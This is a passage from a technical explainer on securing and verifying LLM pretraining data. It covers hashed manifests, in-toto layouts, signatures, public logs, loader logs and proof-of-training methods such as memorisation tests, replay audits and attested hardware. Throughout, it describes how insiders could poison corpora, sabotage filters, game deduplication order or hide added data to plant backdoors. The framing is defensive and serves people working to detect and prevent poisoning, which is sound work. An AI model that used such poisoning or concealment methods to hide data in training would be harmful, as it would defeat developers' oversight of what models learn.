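The code needs a digest because someone can edit the program without changing its version number. Any other file that affects the result also counts as an input, including a classifier's weights, the tokeniser's vocabulary and a list of blocked sites. If the filter downloads the latest blocklist whenever it starts, two runs on the same day can use different lists, and a record that names only the program won't show why their outputs differ.

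The records form a chain because each stage's output is the next stage's input:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | a41f | 7c09 |
| Filters | 7c09 | e2b8 |
| Tokenisation | e2b8 | 51d3 |

If someone rewrites a document between deduplication and filtering, the filter stage will record an input digest other than 7c09. The mismatch shows both that the data changed and when.

The records are also useful later. If the developer learns that one version of a classifier was faulty, they can search the records for its digest to find every corpus that passed through it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging all transformations partly to support such investigations.

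### The in-toto model

Software companies have the same difficulty, since a finished program looks nothing like its source code. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) describe a widely used solution called *in-toto*, which works in three steps.

1. The project owner writes and signs a layout. This file lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each, the expected commands, and rules about which files each step may read, create, change or delete. It also has an expiry date.
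2. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement, called link metadata, with the hashes of the files that went in, the command, the hashes of the files that came out, and by-products such as error messages.
3. The user's software checks the layout's signature and date, looks for enough validly signed links for every step, and tests the files against the rules.

The most important rule is MATCH. For the example corpus, it could require that the filters read the same shards that deduplication produced. The software looks up each file by its path and fails if a file is absent or its hash differs. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend ending each list of rules with one that forbids all other files. If an engineer had put the chat logs among the filters' inputs, this last rule would reject them, provided the link metadata listed them.

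A skipped step also fails the check because its link is missing. This matters for pretraining data because a tokeniser will accept unfiltered shards, since they have the same format as filtered ones.

The paper's example of what happens without such checks is an attack on Linux Mint, a free operating system. Intruders redirected users to a modified disk image. Every package in it had a signature. The image's checksum didn't match the one on the site, but too few people verified the image as a whole. The attackers had a botnet of about a hundred machines within hours.

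If a key is stolen, the damage depends on which key it is:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| For a step that only checks | Report a check that never took place | A clean result from a scan for illegal content that nobody ran |
| For a step that deletes files | Keep files that should have gone | A shard of withdrawn text stays in the corpus |
| For a step that writes files | Pass on altered files | The filters' output contains a rewritten document |
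| The project owner's | Replace the layout | A new layout has no filter stage |

The layout can require several people to perform a step and report the same result, so an attacker would have to steal that many keys.

Torres-Arias and colleagues, who designed in-toto, compared three deployments of it with 30 past attacks on software supply chains and judged that the deployments could have dealt with 83% to 100% of them. None of the attacks was on a language model's training data. The *in-toto security self-assessment*, published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, warns that in-toto's guarantees depend heavily on how an organisation deploys it.

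Datasets are much larger than most software, but their size is manageable. In *Guardians of the Dataverse*, Kautz proposes combining in-toto with Terrapin, which hashes a dataset in 2 MB chunks. Terrapin then combines the digests in a wide Merkle tree, with up to 62,500 digests under each node instead of two. Three rounds of hashing would reduce the 5 TB example corpus to a single digest for the signed statement.

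But in-toto works with files, and a pretraining shard is a single file that holds 100,000 documents. A rule that lets the filter stage rewrite a shard also lets it remove any of those documents, so the developer has to count them to see what happened inside the shard.

### A balance of documents

The two cleaning stages of the example corpus begin with 1 billion documents and end with 620 million. Deduplication logged 250 million removals, and the filters logged 129.9 million.

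unexplained = input − kept − removed as duplicates − removed by filters

= 1,000,000,000 − 620,000,000 − 250,000,000 − 129,900,000 = 100,000

The counts must be exact. In whole millions, the same figures are 620 + 250 + 130 = 1,000, and the gap disappears.

A balance for each stage shows where the documents went missing:

| Stage | Input | Logged removals | Output | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
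| Deduplication | 1,000,000,000 | 250,000,000 | 749,900,000 | 100,000 |
| Filters | 749,900,000 | 129,900,000 | 620,000,000 | 0 |

The loss occurred during deduplication and equals the contents of one shard, which suggests but doesn't prove that a whole shard was dropped. The next step is to compute the balance separately for each of the 10,000 input shards to see how the loss is distributed.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
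|---|---|
| One shard lacks all 100,000 | The program never read it |
| Every shard lacks about 10 | The program silently skips documents with an unusual character encoding |
| 200 shards each lack their last 500 | A machine ran out of memory before writing its final batch |
| The missing documents all come from a few sites | Someone added a rule that doesn't write to the log |

The documents may not be lost. If the program removed 100,000 real duplicates and then lost the file that listed them, the balance would look the same. To tell which happened, the developer would have to find the documents in the input and test whether each has a copy in the output.

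The unexplained number can also be negative. A retry that writes a batch twice inflates the output, and a document that two filters reject may be counted twice among the removals. Recording only the first filter each document failed prevents double-counting of removals.

Losing 0.01% of a general web corpus would hardly affect the model overall, but the loss may be serious if it is concentrated in a language with little data. Even a minor loss is worth an hour's investigation, because a bug that drops 100,000 documents today may drop 10 million after the next code change.

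### What a closed balance misses

Lost and duplicated documents can cancel out in the totals, as files can, so the developer has to compare individual documents as well as totals. Every input document should appear exactly once, either in the output or on a removal list. Exact duplicates share a digest, so the program has to identify each document by its shard and position as well as its digest.

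Matching documents is harder when a stage edits them. The Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, cuts repeated passages out of documents it keeps, which changes their digests. The record then needs a pair of digests for each document, one from before the edit and one from after. For 1 billion documents, these pairs take up 64 GB, a bit over 1% of the corpus.

Even if every item matches, the filter may have made the wrong choices. An insider could change the quality filter to keep every page containing a certain phrase, letting 1,000 poisoned pages through, or to reject 40,000 articles critical of some company and log each one as "low quality". The records would still balance in both cases. The insider wouldn't even have to keep the totals the same, because nobody knows in advance how many documents a good filter would remove.

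Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two ways to sabotage a filter. In an "algorithm swap attack", the attacker replaces the filter with a less accurate one. Someone can detect this by comparing the digest of the code in the stage record with the approved digest. In an "algorithm degradation attack", the attacker interferes with the filter's development, for instance by poisoning the examples used to train a classifier to recognise bad text. The developer then approves the damaged filter, so its digest matches the approved one.

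They suggest canary tests, in which the developer plants known bad samples and checks whether the filter catches them. If a filter that normally stops 990 of 1,000 samples stops only 700, something has changed. It is safer to run the test on a separate copy of a few shards, since the samples that get through would otherwise end up in the training data. Canary tests are good at revealing a general decline in filtering, but they would probably miss an exception the filter makes for one secret phrase, because none of the planted samples would contain it.

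Banerjee and Aarne also advise keeping the filters secret, so that outsiders can't design text to pass them, and dividing the work so that no one person knows them all. They acknowledge that dividing the work slows people down and leaves a few people with unusual power over the pipeline. The division also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice that a filter is behaving oddly.

### Running a stage again

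A stage record is a claim that someone else can test by rerunning the stage with the recorded input, code and settings, then comparing the output's digest with the one in the record. This exposes an operator who named the approved filter but ran another, or anyone who changed the output afterwards and updated the record to match.

Rerunning a bad filter doesn't expose the problem, because the same code produces the same bad results, so someone also has to review the code.

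Filters and tokenisers usually handle each document on its own, so an auditor can rerun them on a sample of shards. The auditor should choose the shards only after the developer has signed the output digests, or a dishonest operator could process just those shards correctly. A small sample will rarely catch a single altered shard, for the same reason that it rarely catches a missing one. Deduplication compares documents across the whole corpus, so the auditor has to rerun it on the whole corpus too.

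Exact repetition is harder than it sounds. Honest reruns often produce different digests, for several reasons.

Hundreds of machines process the corpus at once, so a program that writes documents as they arrive puts them in a different order each time. Sorting the documents by an identifier before writing them makes the order consistent. Another solution is to compare a multiset hash of the documents, which ignores order, instead of a digest of each file. Compressed files can also differ because some formats store the time of compression, in which case the auditor should hash the uncompressed text.

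**Ties among duplicates.** When two pages are copies, the deduplication program has to keep one, and the simplest programs keep whichever they process first. With near-copies, the processing order can also change how many pages are kept. Suppose page A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C are different enough to count as separate. A program that starts with A keeps it, drops B, and then keeps C. If it starts with B, it keeps B and drops the other two. A fixed rule, such as processing documents in the order of their digests, gives the same result every time.

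However, an attacker can exploit a public rule by making trivial edits to a poisoned copy of a popular article until its digest comes first and it replaces the genuine copies. Beating 50 other copies takes about 50 attempts on average. The developer can prevent this by choosing a random number after the crawl, mixing it into the digests, and writing it in the stage record so that the auditor can use it too.

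**Classifier scores.** Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add a classifier's thousands of terms in different orders. If the scores of the 749.9 million documents were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,500 would fall within a millionth of the filter's threshold, and any of these might pass on one machine and fail on another. If the program then packs the passing documents into shards of exactly 100,000, one extra document shifts all the later ones and changes the digest of every shard from that point on.

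Rounding the scores leaves the same problem for scores near a rounding boundary. A better method is to save the scores and run two checks. The auditor applies the threshold to the saved scores, which must reproduce the output exactly, and separately recomputes the scores, which must match the saved ones to within a small tolerance. An attacker could still change the filtering decision for documents whose scores are within that tolerance of the threshold, but not for any others.

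An update can change how the tokeniser splits words or normalises accents, so the same text produces different token IDs. The record therefore needs digests of both the vocabulary and the program. Many tokenisers are reversible, so the auditor can also check the output without an exact rerun, by turning the tokens back into text and comparing it with the input. This detects changes to the text, but not unusual splits of unchanged text.

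If a stage produces identical output every time it runs, the developer can routinely have it repeated under in-toto's rule that several parties must report the same output. Debian, a version of Linux, uses in-toto to have independent parties build the same software and confirm that they get identical files. If a stage's ordering or scores vary between runs, this rule would reject honest work, so the developer has to fix the causes above before turning it on.

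### Who can rewrite the manifest

Stage records have the same weakness as a manifest kept beside the shards. An insider who rewrites the document in shard-02290 can often update the manifest and all later stage records to match, so that both the completeness and integrity checks pass.

The developer therefore has to prevent people who can change the data from also changing the records. Several methods do this, and they stop different attackers.

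### Signatures

The signer computes a digital signature from the manifest with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If one character of the manifest changes, verification fails, and only the holder of the private key can make a valid new signature. For the example corpus, a single signature on the 1 MB shard manifest covers all 5 TB, because the manifest contains the shard digests.

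Meiklejohn and colleagues tested their signing software on large models and found that hashing took nearly all the time. The signature itself added about half a second, and verifying it added about 6 milliseconds.

A signature protects against an intruder, a dishonest mirror operator or an employee who can write to storage but doesn't have the key. Someone who steals the key can get past this protection, and some problems remain even if the key is never stolen.

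A mirror can serve last year's manifest with last year's shards, and every signature and digest will still be valid. The signed part of the manifest therefore needs a version or an expiry date, and the user has to know which version is current.

A signer can also be deceived. An engineer might sign a 9,999-line manifest that a script rebuilt without shard-04217. The signing program can prevent this by refusing to sign unless the manifest has the planned 10,000 lines and the document counts balance. It can't protect an engineer whose computer displays one manifest and signs another.

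The signer may also lie. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, treats every signed statement as a claim by an identified party. The reader first decides whether to trust that party and then verifies the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader knows whose claims to doubt in future, but that is little help if they have already trained a model on the data.

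The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could tamper with a model after training and before publication, so a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. It recommends signing as early as possible and verifying as close as possible to use. For a corpus, this means each stage should sign its output as it finishes, and the next stage should verify that signature before reading the data.

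### Separation of duties

If the engineer who runs the filters also holds the signing key and can edit the storage, the signature protects against everyone except that engineer. The developer can remove this exception by separating the duties, so that one person runs the stage, another approves changes to its code, and a third holds the key. Alternatively, the developer can require two signatures on each manifest. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any change to a dataset or a filter.

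Requiring two signers stops a lone insider or a thief with one key. It doesn't stop two people who collude, or one person whose colleague approves everything. The second signer adds real protection only by computing the digests independently, on another machine and preferably with different software, because otherwise a single compromised tool can give both signers false digests. Two copies of one AI agent shouldn't count as two approvers, since whatever causes one to err will probably affect the other.

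Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow developers down and that this discourages companies from adopting them. A team that changes its filters ten times a day won't wait for two signatures each time. A company could reasonably let people experiment without signatures and require them only for the corpus that goes into a large run.

### Write-once storage

Some storage systems let a user write a file once and then prevent it from being changed or deleted, either forever or for a fixed period. An intruder who later gains full control of the ordinary disks cannot change or delete a manifest kept there, and neither can its signer. Someone who holds the key can still produce a second signed manifest, but the original remains available for comparison.

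If a manifest is wrong when the developer puts it in write-once storage, it stays wrong. The storage also doesn't help if a check reads its expected digests from some other folder. An attacker might find it easiest to change the one line of a script that sets the manifest's location, rather than the protected manifest itself.

The shards are harder to store this way, because laws and courts sometimes require deletion. The developer who had to delete 1,200 documents couldn't remove them from a disk that blocks all deletions. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies recommend an append-only signed database "where feasible" and acknowledge that people may need to delete older material.

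A practical compromise is to make only the manifests, stage records and removal records permanent. At shard level, these take up a few megabytes per version. Document digests need more care, because anyone could use a permanent public list of them to check guesses at short private texts, even after the developer had deleted the texts.

### Public logs

None of these measures stops a publisher from giving different people different data. Suppose a publisher signs two manifests. It sends most users the one with root digest 51d3, and sends one rival laboratory the one with root digest 9e60, which lists a version of shard-03388 that contains poisoned text. The laboratory's download matches its manifest, so all its checks pass, and it has no reason to suspect that anyone else received different data.

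A public append-only log addresses this. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection, because a Merkle tree covers them all. If the laboratory's software accepts only logged manifests, the publisher has to log both, and anyone who looks up the dataset will find two root digests for the same version.

The idea comes from web security. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where site owners can look for certificates that nobody should have issued. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that the system makes bad certificates visible to anybody who looks but doesn't prevent them.

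Sigstore, a project that followed the 2020 attack through the software company SolarWinds, does the same for software. It also relieves people of having to guard a private key for years. Signing works like this:

1. The program creates a new pair of keys for this signature alone.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. It typically expires after about 10 minutes.
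4. The program signs the digest and sends it, with the signature and the certificate, to a public log called Rekor.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The publisher distributes this proof with the files, and no longer needs the private key.

An attacker who takes over the signer's account can still sign a false manifest, but doing so leaves an entry in a public log. The account's real owner will notice the entry if someone at the company monitors the log; otherwise, the log only preserves the evidence.

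The log's operator could also misbehave by showing one version of the log to the laboratory and another to everyone else. To catch this, users or independent monitors have to compare the root digests they receive from the log.

A log entry also records the date, so a developer who logged the root digest before training can't later pass off a cleaner manifest as the original. The entry needs only the 32-byte root, so it reveals almost nothing about the corpus.

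*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) describes an earlier system of this kind for machine learning. A dataset's creator signs a manifest that covers the data and labels, and a ledger returns a receipt that users can check without contacting the ledger.

A developer may want to answer questions about single documents while keeping the rest of the corpus secret. The sorted Merkle tree described earlier can prove that an article is absent, but the proof reveals the digests of its two neighbours. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a version that avoids this. A keyed function scatters the documents over the tree so their positions reveal nothing, and the program mixes a random value into each digest so outsiders can't test guesses against it. With 100 million entries, building the structure took 96 seconds, and each proof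 took tens of microseconds. The example corpus has ten times as many documents, more than their test could hold in memory, but they expect that storing the structure on disk would allow billions.

These proofs concern the data that the developer committed to. They don't show that the model trained on it.

### Tools and official guidance

Most of the finished tools are for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The standard grew out of the same work as the signing software that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested. The signer produces a manifest with the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole manifest, so that nobody can mix files from two versions. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed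 all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF, the standard is also integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

Work on signing has addressed models before datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI's September 2025 paper concentrates on models and says that the same approach can apply to datasets once the software for it is ready. In *From Model to Trust*, a conference talk that July, Maruseac (2025) described groundwork and plans for extending the method to datasets and recording everything in one manifest, so that people could look up which datasets went into a model, or which models used a dataset later found to be poisoned.

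A developer doesn't need to wait for all of it. The signing software hashes whatever files are in a folder, so it should work on a folder of 10,000 shards much as it does on a model. The developer would still have to build the rest of the record, including the removal lists, settings and counts for each stage.

C2PA, an industry group best known for attaching signed histories to photographs and videos, has a format that covers part of this. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to list a model's training data as "ingredients", each with an address and a hash, and how to list a compressed dataset as an ingredient of the uncompressed one. The signed record, called a manifest, can be stored inside a photograph's file, but existing training datasets are text or binary files with no place for one, so it goes in a separate file, which people can lose or forget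 to copy.

The guidance also warns that an attacker can poison a model without altering any document, by changing how the developer divides or orders the training data. It recommends a separate manifest for each division of the data. Developers shouldn't copy its samples exactly, because one labels a file's hash as SHA-1.

The most prominent official advice is the NSA document of May 2025, whose other authors include the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations

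- verify data with cryptographic hashes in storage and in transit;
- sign the original data, and have each person who revises it sign the revision;
- inspect outside data for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it at that point;
- keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed;
- consider demanding a formal certificate from suppliers that their data contains no known compromised material.

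This advice is sound and fits the methods above. It is not binding, and it is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies and defence contractors. The certificate in the last item would cover only the poisoned data the supplier knows about, so a supplier could truthfully sign it after barely examining the corpus.

The NSA and its partners also ask for signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tested Sigstore, its default was ECDSA, which such a computer could break. A developer who wants to follow the guidance with the usual tools will therefore have to change a setting or add a second signature.

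It is unclear how many developers do any of this for pretraining data. There don't appear to be any published figures from 2026 on how many training datasets carry signatures, or any public statement that year by a large developer that it signs its pretraining manifests. Some may do so privately. The closest evidence comes from older tools and suggests that few people use them. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. PyPI, the main library of Python software, dropped support for a similar kind of signature because few people used it and many of the signatures couldn't be verified.

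## Checking what the training run actually read

A developer can have a correct, signed manifest and 10,000 shards that all match it, and still train on different data. The loader's code and settings determine which files it opens, in what order and how often, and what happens when a file won't open.

### Where the loader departs from the plan

Dividing shards evenly among processes can lose data. With 10,000 shards and 48 processes, each process gets 208 shards and 16 are left over. Some loaders drop those 16, while others repeat 32 shards so that every process gets 209. Neither does much harm as long as somebody knows about it.

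Unreadable shards are more troublesome. The loader can stop, which leaves an expensive cluster idle until an engineer wakes up, or it can skip the shard and carry on. Three widely used Python libraries behave as follows by default, at least in recent versions:

| Library | Check of contents | When it can't read a shard |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Datasets | Compares the number of examples with the recorded number, but skips the checksums | Stops with an error |
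| MosaicML Streaming | None, unless the user names a hash function | Retries the download, then stops |
| WebDataset | None | Stops, unless the user supplies a rule for skipping |

In Hugging Face Datasets, the "all_checks" setting also verifies checksums if the dataset's publisher recorded them. MosaicML Streaming checks hashes only if the user requests them both when writing the shards and when reading them. WebDataset reads tar archives, whose checksums cover only each file's header, not its text. These defaults can change, so it is worth checking them for the version in use.

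By default, WebDataset raises an error when it fails to read data, but a training script can have it print a warning and continue instead. The run would then read about the first 62,000 documents of the truncated shard-06105 and continue without the remaining 38,000. The warning would be easy to miss among thousands of other log lines.

Checking every digest before the run begins doesn't guarantee that the run reads the data that was checked, either. Large datasets don't fit in memory, so libraries such as Hugging Face's leave the file on disk and fetch each record when it is needed. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who controls the disk can change a record after the check and before the loader fetches it. In a 30-day run, the time between the two can be weeks.

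Restarts cause another group of faults. A large run saves its weights at regular checkpoints and returns to the latest one when a machine fails. The data loader has to return to the same point in the data. If its saved position is slightly too early or too late, it repeats or skips some text.

Engineers sometimes skip data on purpose. When Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly. The engineers then went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The finished model never learned from those batches, even though they were in the corpus and a digest of the corpus would still match. Published training logs rarely list the records a run read, so it is hard to say how often runs skip data by accident.

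Finally, the loader may read too much. A setting such as "every file in this folder" includes the leftover shard-10000, and an engineer can add the folder of chat logs by typing one extra path.

### Logging every sample

All of these faults become visible if the developer records what the loader delivers and compares it with the plan.

1. Before the run, write down the manifest's root digest, the random seed, how often to read each source, and how many documents that makes from each.
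2. For every document, log the training step, the shard, the position in the shard and the digest. The program should compute the digest from the bytes in memory, as late as possible before they reach the model.
3. At each checkpoint, save the loader's position and the current length of the log together with the weights.
4. Look up every logged digest in the manifest, count how often the run has read each document, and compare the counts for each source with the plan.
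5. After a restart, mark all log entries later than the restored checkpoint as undone, because the restored weights contain no trace of them.

A log entry needs about 42 bytes: 4 for the step, 2 for the shard, 4 for the position and 32 for a SHA-256 digest. For the example corpus, this comes to 42 GB, less than 1% of the text. If the loader packs text into fixed-length sequences, it will split some documents, so the log also has to record which tokens went into which sequence.

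The comparison in step 4 is exact if the plan fixes the order of the data. Many loaders draw at random from several sources, so some deviation from the plan is normal. If a source has a planned share *w* and the loader has drawn *n* documents, the expected number from that source is *nw*, with a standard deviation of √(*nw*(1 − *w*)). After 100 million documents, a source with a 5% share should have supplied about 5 million, with a standard deviation of about 2,200. A shortfall of 50,000 is only 1% of the expected number, but it is about 23 standard deviations, so something is wrong with the loader or its settings.

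The developer can detect the chat logs even sooner because the manifest doesn't list their digests. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the developer would find out within 4 billion tokens, provided the run had read any of the logs by then.

The log needs separate storage and signatures, just as the manifest does. Otherwise, an insider who adds data to the run can also delete the log entries that record it.

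### A restart that keeps the totals right

Suppose two readers share the shards of the example corpus. Reader A takes the even-numbered shards and reader B takes the odd-numbered ones. Each shard fills 25 training steps of 4 million tokens each.

When the run saves a checkpoint at step 100,000, each reader has delivered 2,000 shards. Reader A has just finished shard-03998 but hasn't updated its counter yet. Reader B has fetched shard-04001 into memory and already counted it as done. At step 100,600 a machine fails, and the run goes back to the checkpoint.

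Reader A now delivers shard-03998 a second time, and reader B continues with shard-04003. No program reports an error. From then on, whichever reader has text ready supplies the next batch, and the run ends after the planned 250,000 steps. With the undone entries removed, the log gives these totals:

| | Planned | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
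| Shards delivered, with repeats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Different shards delivered | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Deliveries of shard-03998 | 1 | 2 |
| Deliveries of shard-04001 | 1 | 0 |

The model trained on shard-04001 between steps 100,000 and 100,600, but the restart discarded those updates. An engineer who forgot to mark the undone entries would find shard-04001 in the log exactly once, as planned, and 24 shards listed twice, although only shard-03998 affected the final weights twice.

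It is better to check the log before the run ends, because the first entries after the restart already show both errors. Reader A should have continued with shard-04000 and reader B with shard-04001. If the developer notices within the hour, the least wasteful remedy is to return to the checkpoint again with the right positions. If the developer notices later, they can put shard-04001 at the end of the queue and record the repeat of shard-03998 as a known deviation.

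### "On the listed data and nothing else"

A log of this sort is enough for a developer who trusts the people running the cluster. A regulator, a customer or a rival government may want proof that the developer trained the model on the listed data and on nothing else.

An outsider can look for evidence that the listed documents were used in training, because the manifest names them and a model usually predicts text better just after training on it. Checking for unlisted documents is harder, because there is no list of all other texts to try. If a developer mixed 1,000 unlisted documents into the billion listed ones, every listed document would still pass its test.

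Unlisted data can also enter outside the logged run. The developer may have started from pretrained weights or trained the model a little further after the last checkpoint. The proof therefore has to cover the first weights, the last weights and every update between them.

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run, but that takes as much compute as the original, and because of rounding, even a faithful repeat ends with slightly different weights. To use less compute, researchers have tried either searching the checkpoints for signs of cheating or controlling the training program so tightly that unlisted data can't get in unnoticed.

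### Looking for traces of the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined this problem, which they called "proof of training data", and proposed an early set of tests. The developer gives a verifier the data in training order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint fits the segment of data used just before it was saved.

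Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to what it has just read. They define the memorisation of a document *d* at a given checkpoint as

average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d* and then slowly falls. The verifier measures the jump for a sample of the segment's documents and for held-out documents, which the model has never seen.

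A verifier can estimate the most a developer could have skipped by finding the level that 10% of the held-out documents fall below, then dividing the share of a segment's documents below that level by 10%. For example, if only 1% of the documents the model trained on fall below the level and the developer skipped half of the segment, the share will be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing by 10% gives 0.55, so the developer skipped at most about 55% of the segment. For a segment the model trained on in full, the same calculation gives 0.1.

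Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated runs that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment. The test could distinguish even small omissions from honest training by sampling only 1% of the documents. Because the result is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to retrain that segment and compare the weights, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

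Added data was harder to find. The memorisation test didn't detect it, because the verifier didn't know which documents to test, but retraining did. The researchers added 50% more web text, or 5% of program code, to one of the run's 18 segments. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it on the declared data alone gave noticeably different weights.

But the verifier can retrain only a few segments and has to choose which ones. A developer can hide the unusual movement of the weights by removing as much data as they add. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments and can't detect a backdoor inserted through a handful of examples. If the engineer's chat logs made up 0.1% of the text, they would be far smaller than the smallest addition in the experiment.

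Their proposal to derive the run's random seed from the training data also deserves wider use. The developer hashes every document, hashes the list of digests together with a random number, and uses the result as the seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later claims to have used a slightly different corpus, that corpus will produce a completely different order, which won't fit the checkpoints. This stops a developer from substituting a cleaner manifest later, but not from mixing batches of a secret corpus into the run.

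The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any retraining. The verifier must see the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The largest model examined was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Its published checkpoints showed the memorisation pattern more clearly than those of smaller models. The pattern seemed weaker near the end of training, when the updates get smaller. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the run itself produces much of the training data.

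### Replaying parts of the run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on replay. It is meant for a customer who pays a computing company to adapt an existing model and wants to know whether the company did the job as agreed. This adaptation happens after pretraining.

The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and all the settings. The company trains the model, saves its checkpoints, and records their Merkle root on a blockchain. A committee then replays a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints. As with rerunning a filter on a sample of shards, the sample has to be drawn after the company has recorded the root.

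For each interval, a committee member starts from the company's first checkpoint and repeats the declared steps. The member then computes the gradient (the direction in which training would next push the weights) at both their own end point and the company's, using the same batch. Processors produce small differences even when the company has reported its training honestly, and Su and colleagues measured these in advance on ten types of GPU. The member rejects the interval if the differences exceed three times the measured limits.

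The method rejected every interval in which the company had left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision or altered the input. In a harder test, an attacker added a small push towards a wrong answer to each ordinary update, which amounts to mixing in unlisted examples. Without any check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. When the attacker had to keep within the limits, none changed. Su and colleagues also ran the attack against their own version of the 2023 memorisation test, and it again changed 86% of the targeted answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2023 authors never claimed to catch changes that small.

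These perfect scores apply to intervals that the committee opens. The cost estimate assumes a million-step run divided into 500 intervals, of which the committee replays 25. The chance of catching the company is 5% if it cheats in one interval and about 40% if it cheats in ten.

Su and colleagues make up for this by requiring the company to pay a deposit, which it loses if an interval fails. By the paper's formula, with the suggested allowance for false alarms, deterring someone who tampers with one interval takes a deposit of about 21 times what the successful attack would be worth to the company, less the customer's fee. That may deter a contractor who wants to save on electricity, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service that wants a hidden flaw in a widely used model.

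The paper estimates that a 5% audit by a committee of five adds 14.3% more computation. It isn't clear how this fits the protocol, in which five members who each replay 5% of the steps would together repeat 25% of the run. The largest model was Qwen3-4B, and the estimate covers training only 25 million of its parameters. The protocol lets every committee member see the data, requires a majority of them to be honest, and doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state.

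### Hashing inside attested hardware

PAL\*M monitors the entire run, so nobody has to choose what to replay. It uses processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner, and produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Chantasantitam and colleagues combined an Intel processor that can do this with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that has a similar feature.

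The training program runs inside the isolated area, while the dataset stays on an ordinary disk that the attacker may control. Whenever the loader fetches a record, the program hashes the record together with the requested index and adds the result to a multiset hash, which is the same whatever order the records are read in. If the loader requests record 12 and the disk returns record 7, the final hash will be wrong, even if the disk later returns record 12 when the loader requests record 7.

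At the end of training, the hardware signs digests of the program, the settings, the data as read and the finished model. The verifier compares the data digest with a reference value from a trusted source, without needing to see the data.

This supports the "nothing else" part of the claim. If the chat logs come through the loader, they change the multiset hash, and letting them in any other way requires changing the program, so its digest will differ from the approved one. The verifier has to know that the approved program accepts training data only through the loader, which takes a careful reading of the code. For a fine-tuned model, the attestation also identifies the starting model, but an earlier attestation is needed to cover that model's own training.

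Training GPT-2 took 401 minutes without these measurements and 425 minutes with them, which is 5.9% longer. Fine-tuning three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters took 1.4% to 2.1% longer with the measurements. These percentages are calculated from the paper's running times and differ slightly from the percentages it reports. All the times, with and without the measurements, come from the isolated machine, so they don't show how much the isolation itself slows training. The measurements added almost no time when the program could load the whole dataset into protected memory and hash it once.

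The multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so the billion documents of the example corpus would take one processor core 28 days, compared with 83 minutes for plain SHA-256. This is still practical when spread over the hundreds of cores that feed a large run, and the prototype is written in Python, so it could surely be made faster.

Scale and physical access are greater obstacles. The full training test used a model with 124 million parameters on one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of training across many machines to future work. They also exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory bus. That exclusion is reasonable when a cloud customer fears another tenant, but much less so when the suspect is the developer, who has physical access to the servers.

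### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its secret inputs. It needs no trusted hardware or committee. Producing the proof takes heavy computation, but checking it takes very little time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove which dataset a developer used for fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The developer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset and digests of the starting model and the settings. For every training step, the developer then proves that each example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the update follows from those examples. Finally, the developer combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

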